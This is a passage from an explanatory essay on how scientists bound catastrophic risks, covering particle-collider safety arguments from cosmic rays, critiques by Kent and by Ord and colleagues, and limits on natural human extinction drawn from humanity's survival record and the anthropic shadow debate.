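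Present technology is far too weak to make this a practical weapon. A push like DART's would take about two centuries to move an asteroid of that size by nine Earth radii, roughly what the most distant of those near misses would require. An attacker would also have to steer the asteroid precisely enough to hit a chosen country. Astronomers elsewhere could see the orbit change, and other governments could try to push the asteroid back. A much more powerful system, perhaps using nuclear explosives, would leave them less time to respond.

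Deliberately deflecting an asteroid toward Earth would remove the main advantages of the search. An asteroid that astronomers had cleared for a century could become dangerous after a single push, and the attacker could use the catalog to choose which one to move. The claim that no known asteroid will hit Earth assumes that nobody changes an asteroid's course.

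## Particle colliders: bounding hazards nobody has listed

A particle collider smashes particles together at almost the speed of light to create conditions that nobody has studied. The physicists who build one therefore can't be sure they have listed everything that might go wrong, whereas astronomers looking for asteroids know what the threat is. Most of the worry has been about two colliders: the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which began work at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, first switched on near Geneva in 2008.

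People have mainly feared three disasters:

- A collision might make a strangelet, a lump of hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert every atomic nucleus it met into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.
- A collision might make a microscopic black hole that settled inside the Earth and swallowed it.
- If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a collision might start vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

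Physicists have theoretical reasons to dismiss all three. For example, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions for a dangerous strangelet. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, last long enough even in tiny lumps, carry a negative charge, and form in a collision. They consider each unlikely. But physicists build colliders partly to test such theories, so they also wanted an argument that would hold even if the theories were wrong.

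### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei, and some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. If such collisions could set off a catastrophe, one should have happened long ago. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument against vacuum decay in 1983.

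*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), written at CERN's request, compares the number of natural collisions with the number the LHC would make. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so it needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match the collision energy of two LHC protons meeting head-on. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC was planned to produce about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of its two main detectors.

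| Where cosmic rays have struck | Equivalent number of complete LHC programs |
|---|---|
| Earth | 100,000 |
| Sun | 1 billion |
| All stars in the visible universe | 10³¹ |

By the same estimate, the universe repeats the whole LHC program about 3 × 10¹³ times every second.

As with the cattle in the minefield, if n programs have been harmless, the risk from one more is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The Earth's survival alone would put the upper bound on the LHC's risk at about 1 in 33,000, which is not reassuring when the whole planet is at stake. The Sun's survival lowers the bound to 3 in a billion, and the survival of stars throughout the visible universe lowers it to 3 in 10³¹.

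The claim behind these numbers is universal:

∀h: if LHC collisions could set off catastrophe h, cosmic rays would already have set it off.

The calculation does not depend on what h is, so it covers hazards that nobody has thought of. Ellis and colleagues also apply it to magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might make protons decay, and write that they could extend it to other exotic phenomena.

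The argument depends on the premise that the products of a natural collision are as dangerous as those of a collision in the machine. This is reasonable for vacuum decay, since the bubble would expand however fast the colliding particles had been moving. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate of 10⁴⁷ natural collisions comparable to RHIC's in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ that RHIC was due to make in ten years. However, the premise can fail for black holes and strangelets.

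### Slow black holes

A cosmic ray's momentum carries the products of its collision forward at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so some products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might therefore fly through the Earth and do no harm, while an identical one made at the LHC might stay and grow.

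*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) shows that an electrically charged black hole would slow down as it passed through matter. The Earth could stop one with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, half the LHC's maximum collision energy, and the Sun could stop much heavier ones. The survival of both is good evidence against charged black holes. But a neutral black hole interacts with matter only through gravity, and neither the Earth nor the Sun could stop it.

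Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to denser objects. A white dwarf is the remains of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball roughly the size of the Earth. A neutron star packs a similar mass into a ball about 20 kilometers across. Both are dense enough to stop fast neutral black holes, which would then consume the star from inside.

The LHC could make black holes only if gravity is much stronger than usual at very short distances, as it is in some theories with extra dimensions of space. Beyond a certain crossover distance, gravity returns to its ordinary strength. Giddings and Mangano divide these theories into two overlapping groups:

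- If the crossover distance is less than about 20 nanometers, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the solar system would reach its natural end first.
- If the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometers, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

Every possible distance falls into at least one group. Giddings and Mangano also chose assumptions unfavorable to their conclusion, using the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. In theories with seven dimensions in total, for example, a black hole would take at least 6 billion years to consume the Earth but at most about 80 million to consume a white dwarf with the Sun's mass. Astronomers know of massive white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

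Neutron stars provide a second check, but their magnetic fields reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano avoid this problem by considering neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. A cosmic ray can hit the ordinary star and make a neutral black hole, which then flies into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. This check would be weaker if the most energetic cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei, because each proton or neutron carries only a small share of a heavy nucleus's energy.

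### Slow strangelets

Strangelets raise the same difficulty. Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon as a test case because it has iron on its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron there about 10²⁸ times at energies that an older Brookhaven accelerator could reach, and the Moon is still made of ordinary matter. But a fast strangelet might break up in the lunar soil before it slowed enough to start converting the soil.

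In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the products would be slow. Any strangelets would drift into the gas clouds that form stars, and a star that turned into strange matter would explode like a supernova. Because astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, they set a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk from ten years of RHIC.

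This bound also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second, but decayed before a star could form, might do harm at RHIC and leave no trace in the sky. Jaffe and colleagues accept this, but point out that this limit on the evidence doesn't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely to exist.

RHIC later provided better evidence. Ellis and colleagues report that its collisions produce particles in the proportions expected at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would fall apart at a tiny fraction of that temperature, so they compare the chance of making one to the chance of "producing an icecube in a furnace". They expect strangelets to be even less likely at the LHC, where collisions leave protons and neutrons more thinly spread.

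These repairs make the cosmic-ray argument less general. Giddings and Mangano had to work out how a black hole would absorb matter, and the strangelet bounds depend on how fast strangelets move and how long they last. Nobody can do such calculations for a hazard that nobody has imagined. Giddings and Mangano think their bounds probably extend to other dangerous objects that interact with matter about as readily as the black holes they studied. The argument still covers unknown hazards that would spread regardless of their initial speed, but it is only suggestive for other unknown hazards.

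### Evidence from survivors

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. Evidence from the Earth's survival has this bias, because if a cosmic ray had destroyed the planet, nobody would be here to count the collisions. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that even if vacuum decay sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, we would still find ourselves in a region that had escaped.

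For black holes and strangelets, the solution is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. The other planets of the solar system have not collapsed, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. This does not work for vacuum decay, because its bubble would expand at the speed of light and we could not see a destroyed region before the bubble reached us.

Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date of the Earth's formation. Suppose catastrophes strike any given place at random, on average once every τ years. The chance that the place survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang, which astronomers estimate from models of how stars and heavy elements build up. Only planets that survive can have observers, so the formation dates that observers find for their own planets follow a distribution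 proportional to

f(t) · e^(−t/τ).

If catastrophes are frequent, the second factor removes most of the late planets, and nearly all observers live on early ones.

For example, suppose that equal numbers of habitable planets form 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang. Without catastrophes, half of all observers would live on the later planets. If a catastrophe strikes every billion years on average, the later planets have to survive an extra 4 billion years, so only about 2 percent (e⁻⁴) as many of them last long enough to have observers. Observers on a late planet would have good reason to doubt that catastrophes are so frequent.

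Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve, but the result does not depend on it. If evolution takes a further time a, the chance of survival becomes e^(−t/τ) · e^(−a/τ). The second factor is the same for early and late planets, so it does not change their relative numbers.

The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom calculate that if such catastrophes struck more often than once every 1.1 billion years on average, an observer would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of living on a planet that formed so late. They conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that the catastrophes strike less than about once in a billion years. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is once in 2.5 billion years.

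This bound covers any natural event that permanently sterilizes or destroys a planet, provided the event's rate does not depend on human activity. Besides the three collider fears, Tegmark and Bostrom mention asteroid impacts, nearby exploding stars and hostile robots colonizing space. The bound does not cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or other dangers that need human technology. It also does not cover natural disasters that would kill every human but leave the planet habitable. How long humanity has survived is a better guide to their risk.

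Colliders are human technology, but the bound applies to them indirectly because nature makes the same collisions. Tegmark and Bostrom, citing Jaffe and colleagues, say natural collisions would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would. Dividing the bound of one in a billion per year by 1,000 gives a collider risk of at most 10⁻¹² per year. For vacuum decay, the limit is far lower. At one catastrophe per 1.1 billion years, we would expect about a dozen in the history of the universe, over 10⁴⁷ collisions. RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would then carry a risk of about 10⁻³⁵.

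Tegmark and Bostrom acknowledge that their planet-formation model could be off by about 20 percent and that the catastrophe rate might vary over time, but they expect such errors to change the result by only a modest factor. A more serious objection is that the method treats us as typical observers, an assumption philosophers dispute.

### Was the early reassurance justified?

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that bounds of this kind did not leave plenty of room for error, as physicists had told the public before RHIC opened. Dar and colleagues called their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ safe and stringent. But a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing 6 billion people is equivalent, in expected deaths, to killing 120 people for certain, and Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC on those terms. Dar and colleagues also wrote that RHIC could safely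 run for 500 million years. At their limit, a run that long would be expected to destroy the Earth once.

In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues called a bound of 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". Kent guesses at how they came to write this. If RHIC were certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), or practically zero. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would survive with probability e⁻¹, or 37 percent. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

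Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism and improved their bounds tenfold. The weakest bound then limited the probability of catastrophe to 1 in 100,000, which still allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. According to Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, they also acknowledged that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties could escape all the bounds.

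Kent derived an acceptable risk from British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the risk of serious harm to a small group below one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent roughly estimates that counting the lives of future generations as well would lower the limit to 10⁻²². Tegmark and Bostrom's later figure of 10⁻¹², or 0.006 expected deaths per year, is much lower than 120 in ten years but still a thousand times the 10⁻¹⁵ limit.

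Physicists and officials had several replies. De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply such a small probability by the world's population. Kent answers that risk analysts normally treat a small chance of many deaths as at least as bad as the expected number of deaths happening for certain. Others suggested that a collider is acceptable if it is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid, a risk Kent puts at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ per year. But people aren't normally entitled to impose an avoidable risk just because an unavoidable one is larger. Kent has more sympathy for the reply that RHIC might lead to discoveries that save lives, but points out that this would justify taking a risk without showing that it was negligible.

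Jaffe and colleagues mainly reply that they never needed the bounds, because established physics already rules out a disaster. Kent does not dispute this, and notes that a bound is only an upper limit, so the true risk may be exactly zero. His criticism shows that physicists misdescribed their evidence, not that RHIC was dangerous.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raise a problem that applies to theoretical arguments and bounds alike. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really calculated the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

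P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about a thousand times the stated one, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand may be optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3 percent chance of failing. Experts can also overlook something important even when they know the stakes are high. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers neglected the contribution of one form of lithium,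 and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected its safety case for the selection effect.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Another objection is that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no known way for it to do so, and that refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Their own argument could also be flawed, but even a 10 percent chance that it is right would raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

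The weakest part of the calculation is the second "one in a thousand", the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this should be. If it were one in a million, the total would be only 2 × 10⁻⁹, twice the stated risk. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, correcting Dar and colleagues' argument for the selection effect left a bound of 10⁻¹² per year, which is lower than their original figure.

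Still, an unknown number offers little reassurance. Ord and colleagues calculated that if the world would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no argument for a figure that low, and thought the LHC's safety report should not settle the question.

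A defender can reduce the problem by adding independent arguments, much as a company adds layers of security to a network. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for doing this. Giddings and Mangano's first argument is that tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking predicted. If that is wrong, a black hole should keep its electric charge, so the Earth or the Sun would have caught the ones that cosmic rays made, and both have survived. If that is wrong too, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars is evidence of safety. This last argument assumes that the first two have failed, so a mistake about evaporation cannot undermine it.

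Different arguments can also fail for the same reason. Kent warns that the theoretical case against strangelets and the bounds from the Moon and stars are not independent, because both rely on assumptions about how strangelets behave.

### Larger colliders

According to Actu Alt Plus' *10 millions de milliards de collisions au LHC* (2026), physicists found no microscopic black holes in the collisions that the LHC's CMS detector recorded from 2016 to 2018. This rules out their production at up to 11.4 TeV, 88 percent of the available energy. Physicists expect to recognize a black hole by the burst of particles it decays into, so the result is weaker evidence against black holes that never decay, the kind people fear. The Earth's survival since the LHC started in 2008 adds little evidence, both because of the selection effect and because a trapped black hole could take thousands of years to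 grow. CERN shut the LHC down in June for an upgrade that will last until 2030 (Ware, *CERN shuts down Large Hadron Collider until 2030*, 2026).

CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider, could eventually collide protons at 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's energy. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, writes that its construction is far from guaranteed. The first machine planned for the tunnel would collide electrons with their antiparticles at much lower energies. The safety plans in the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) mainly concern protecting people on and near the site of this first machine.

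The cosmic-ray argument weakens as colliders become more powerful. The cosmic-ray energy needed to match a collider grows with the square of the collider's energy, so matching a 100 TeV collider takes cosmic rays about 50 times as energetic as matching the LHC does. The number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls roughly with the square of that energy, so these are about 2,500 times rarer. The Earth has therefore been through the equivalent of about 40 LHC-sized programs at the higher energy, compared with 100,000 at the LHC's energy. That is too few for a useful bound, although the hundred billion stars in our galaxy would still provide a very strong one.

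The calculations for slow black holes must also be redone at each new energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, did this for a 100 TeV collider and excluded stable black holes with an electric charge. According to *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024), they also found that in theories with more than six dimensions, a black hole in the Earth would take longer than the lifetime of the solar system to grow to a noticeable size. With fewer dimensions, the case for safety must rely on evidence from stars.

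Arguments from cosmic rays cannot rule out hazards from an experiment whose conditions have never occurred in nature. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 physicists about vacuum decay and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that our vacuum could decay at all and, if it could, an 18.8 percent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay. Answers to the second question were sharply split. Eleven respondents answered zero, four of them reasoning that the universe would already have triggered any possible decay. Five gave 90 percent or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow, perhaps with an accelerator as large as the Sun.

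Stone and colleagues stress that their survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned colliders. It also drew so few replies that it is a poor guide to what physicists in general believe. Some who declined to take part feared that the press would use the results to revive the old scares.

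## The human survival record: bounding all natural extinction risks at once

Physicists put an upper bound on the risk from colliders by counting natural collisions that had done no harm. We can similarly bound the risk of human extinction from all natural causes combined by counting the years humanity has survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude that the chance of natural extinction in a given year is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

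The total risk of natural extinction is hard to estimate by adding up the probabilities of individual hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Many of those probabilities are very uncertain, and nobody could be confident that the list of hazards was complete.

### The calculation

Suppose natural causes have the same chance μ of wiping out humanity every year. The probability of surviving T years is then

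(1 − μ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−μT).

Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take T to be 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would be about e^(−14.3), or 1 in 1.6 million. (Their threshold was one in a million, which gives a rate of 1 in 14,500 before rounding.) If μ were 1 in 87,000, the probability would be about e^(−2.3), or 1 in 10.

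Longer records give tighter limits:

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that makes survival a 1-in-10 event | Yearly risk that makes survival a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
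| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Nothing in the formula refers to a cause of extinction. If there are several causes, μ is roughly the sum of their separate rates, so a limit on the total is also a limit on each one, including those that nobody has thought of. The result is a universal claim:

∀h: if h is a natural cause of extinction, its yearly chance is below 1 in 14,000.

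This is a cap on the risk, and it still allows a 0.7 percent chance of extinction per century.

The one-in-a-million figure is the probability that we would have survived if the risk were 1 in 14,000, which is different from the probability that the risk is 1 in 14,000. That probability also depends on what someone believed before considering the evidence, but the evidence is strong enough to outweigh most prior beliefs. Someone who began 99.9 percent sure that the risk was 1 in 14,000, and otherwise thought it negligible, should afterward think there is only about a 1 in 1,600 chance that it is 1 in 14,000.

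The risk need not have been constant. If it varied, the same calculation limits its average over the whole period.

### Other species and known hazards

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limits with the extinction rates of other species. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a similar background rate for vertebrates, 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 1 in 500,000 per year. The typical hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 970,000 years, a figure corrected for gaps in the fossil record.

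These rates fit the limits from our own species' record, but those for mammals and vertebrates are higher than the tightest limit, 1 in 870,000. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because we are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a genus survives as long as any of its species does, and *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals all died out. The limit of 1 in 87,000 is therefore safer to rely on.

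Known natural hazards are also rare enough to fit these limits. Asteroids over 5 kilometers wide hit about once in 6 million years, and even a broad count of mass extinctions includes only 18 in the past 541 million years. Supervolcanoes come closest to the limits. By one estimate, an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers happens every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this rate exceeds their most cautious limit, but that limit is once in 14,000 years, which is slightly more frequent. At the estimated rate, humanity has lived through about a dozen such eruptions, so most of them cannot be deadly to the whole species.

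The largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. But archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great ape species show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

### The anthropic shadow

The human record is open to the same objection as the Earth's survival of cosmic rays, that only survivors are there to examine it.

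Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) develop this objection in *Anthropic Shadow*. They call the part of possible history that no observer could find in their own past the "anthropic shadow", and argue that it makes people underestimate how often very destructive events happen.

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. In a given period, each has a 50 percent chance of a gigantic eruption, which its inhabitants have a 10 percent chance of surviving. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. If the survivors took 9 percent as the chance of an eruption, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. If every eruption killed everyone, survivors would never find one in their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that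 for events certain to kill everyone, we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

They see a possible sign of the shadow in the Earth's craters, because almost none are both large and recent. Chance could produce a similar gap, because large impacts are rare and few would fall within a short recent period.

The bias matters most for hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from the Earth's own history, such as supervolcanoes. It matters less for asteroids and passing stars, because astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes and study the Sun's neighborhood directly.

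### How much could the bias matter?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this effect could have distorted their result. They define observers as members of a species that can collect and analyze evidence about its own past, for example by dating fossils. Early humans could not do this. If becoming observers takes a long time, any species that does so will have a long survival record. They therefore recalculated the limits, taking it as given that humans became observers before they could die out.

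In their simplest model, one chance event turns early humans into observers, and it is equally likely every year. The bias is greatest if this event is extremely improbable. The factor e^(−μT) then becomes

(1 + μT) · e^(−μT).

Even in this case, the limit of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

The effect is small because a species that faces a high risk has to become observers quickly, before it goes extinct. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, and becoming observers typically takes a million. Nearly all such species die out first. The few that become observers do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they find a short survival record. Ours is long, which is still evidence against a high risk.

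The bias grows if a species must pass through many separate steps to produce observers. With two steps, the lucky species in this example would have a record of about 2,000 years, and with 200 steps, about 200,000 years. In the extreme case, every species needs the same time to produce observers. If that time were 200,000 years, all observers would have a record at least as long as ours, and we could learn nothing about the risk from the record by this method.

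Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, a species would have about a 1 in 500 million chance (they print 1 in 200 million) of lasting 200,000 years. A species could also get lucky by developing science within its first 10,000 years. Unless that is even less likely than surviving for 200,000 years, most observers at that level of risk would have short survival records. The timing of human culture also seems to have been flexible. Art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some people in Africa had them as early as 164,000 years ago.

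### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the original calculation needed no correction. Thomas imagines two people. Jack lives on Earth, where supervolcanoes sometimes erupt and may kill everyone. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no such danger, and has studied Earth's whole history.

Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out the Earthlings. Since she finds that they have survived for a very long time, she can reasonably conclude that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything Jill knows about both planets, except that he knows "I am Jack" where she knows "I am Jill", and neither fact affects how often volcanoes erupt. Jack should therefore reach the same conclusion. It makes no difference that he could not have discovered a fatal eruption, because what someone should believe depends on the evidence they have,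 not on what other evidence they could have had.

Thomas also explains what is wrong with using the factor of 5.5 as a correction. Suppose Jack knows that the Earth has been through eleven periods and had one eruption, which people survived. As before, people have a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Jack compares two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11.

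| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| People survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 10% |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a single eruption is about four times as likely if the true chance is 1 in 2 as if it is 1 in 11. But the first row favors 1 in 11 by about 280 to 1, because people would hardly ever survive eleven periods if the chance were 1 in 2. Overall, the evidence favors 1 in 11, the frequency Jack observed, by about 72 to 1. Ćirković and colleagues use only the second row.

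Thomas finds the same omission in the 2019 test for bias. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans lasted long enough to become observers, but this is itself evidence that the risk is low. The full evidence is that humans have lasted 200,000 years and became observers within that time. The probability of both is e^(−μT), the chance of lasting that long, multiplied by the chance that a species that does so has produced observers by then. The second factor is the same for every value of μ, so the original limits stand, even if becoming observers takes a fixed 200,000 years. By the same reasoning, Thomas raises Tegmark and Bostrom's lower limit on the average time between cosmic catastrophes from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years.

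In *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), Crisford made a related argument about a hypothetical planet where the color of the sky depends on past catastrophes. People there who see a blue sky will, as a group, have had unusually few catastrophes. But someone who already knows the planet's history learns nothing more about the risk from the color of the sky.

### Which observers count?

Supporters of the shadow can reply that the universe is large. Suppose a million planets each produce a species like early humans, every species needs 200,000 years to become observers, and the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 20,000. About 45 species will survive that long. Their members will all find a 200,000-year survival record, and if they reason as Jack does, they will conclude that the risk is probably much lower than it is. Since some lucky observers were almost certain to exist, it seems wrong for any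 of them to treat their existence as evidence of safety.

A recent method for reasoning about life on other planets can make this reply precise. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) judges a hypothesis by multiplying the probability that somebody with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person at random from all observers. Doubling the number of observers doubles the first probability and halves the second, so your existence supports only the conclusion that the universe was likely to contain at least one observer. In the example with a million planets, at least one observer is almost certain whether the yearly risk is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a million, so our survival would hardly help us decide between them.

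However, this result depends on leaving early humans out of the count. If we count them as observers, and assume that each species has the same number of people alive every year, then a high extinction risk means that most people live early in a short-lived species and few live 200,000 years in, as we do. By the same method, a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000 then fits our position about 800 times better than 1 in 20,000. (Counting this way also gives evidence against extremely low risks, under which most people would live much later than we do. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument.) Brewer and colleagues argue that whom we count does not affect the conclusions as long as the group is large enough for the question, but a question about how long humans survive seems to require a group that includes early humans.

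Thomas avoids the problem by holding that, in ordinary situations, we should match our beliefs to known chances without first asking how many observers each outcome would produce. For example, we would still estimate a coin's bias even if the result of a toss might affect the future population. Thomas admits that this principle is disputable, but it seems a safer starting point than any theory about which observers to count.

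The practical disagreement is fairly small, because even under the method Thomas rejects, the bias is serious only if observers need a nearly fixed time to appear. The fossil records of other species also support a low extinction rate, and we could have existed to study those species even if they had died out much sooner.

Turchin draws a more worrying conclusion from the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*. He estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the time we should expect the Earth to stay habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. But he argues that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. He is particularly worried about runaway global warming. If Thomas is right, our long survival is no special reason to think the world is this fragile, though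 it does not show that nature can withstand everything we might do to it.

### What the record leaves out

The bound applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Our ancestors did not face nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, so their survival is no evidence that we would survive them. It is also little evidence of how we would fare against an enemy who studies our defenses before choosing how to attack.

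Modern life can also make natural hazards worse. A violent solar storm, for example, could now cut off electricity that people depend on. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a disease that would once have died out locally but now spreads by air travel, and a small asteroid that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack. The bound is still useful in such cases. Anyone who thinks that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to explain how modern conditions made the danger at least 14 times worse, or 870 times worse under the tightest bound.

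The bound also covers only extinction. To cause extinction, according to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A plague that killed half of humanity every 10,000 years would be consistent with our survival record.

### Eighty years of nuclear weapons

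The 95 percent limit of 3/n, used earlier for colliders, is known as the rule of three. It works because (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of no events in n independent trials, falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. For 200,000 years without extinction, the rule gives a limit of 1 in 67,000 per year.

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, so by the end of 2026 the world had gone 77 years with at least two nuclear powers and no nuclear war between them. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/77, or about 1 in 26, on the annual probability of such a war. At that rate, the chance of one within a century would be 98 percent. The limit would fall to 1 in 14,000 only after 42,000 years without a nuclear war. Even the limit of 1 in 26 assumes that every year is equally dangerous, although arsenals and relations between governments have changed a great deal.

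Because the record is so short, people have to use other evidence, such as near misses. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, which would put the risk in 1962 at 1 in 3,000 or higher. That is more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk, which suggests to them that the risks people create are probably greater than natural ones.

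But 1962 was an exceptional year. If it carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and every other year since 1949 carried none, the average risk of extinction from nuclear war was about 1 in 230,000 per year. That is lower than the limit of 1 in 87,000 on natural risk, though higher than the limit of 1 in 870,000. The other years surely carried some risk, and the one-in-a-thousand chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction is only an assumption. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on judgments about modern dangers that cannot be checked against the survival record.

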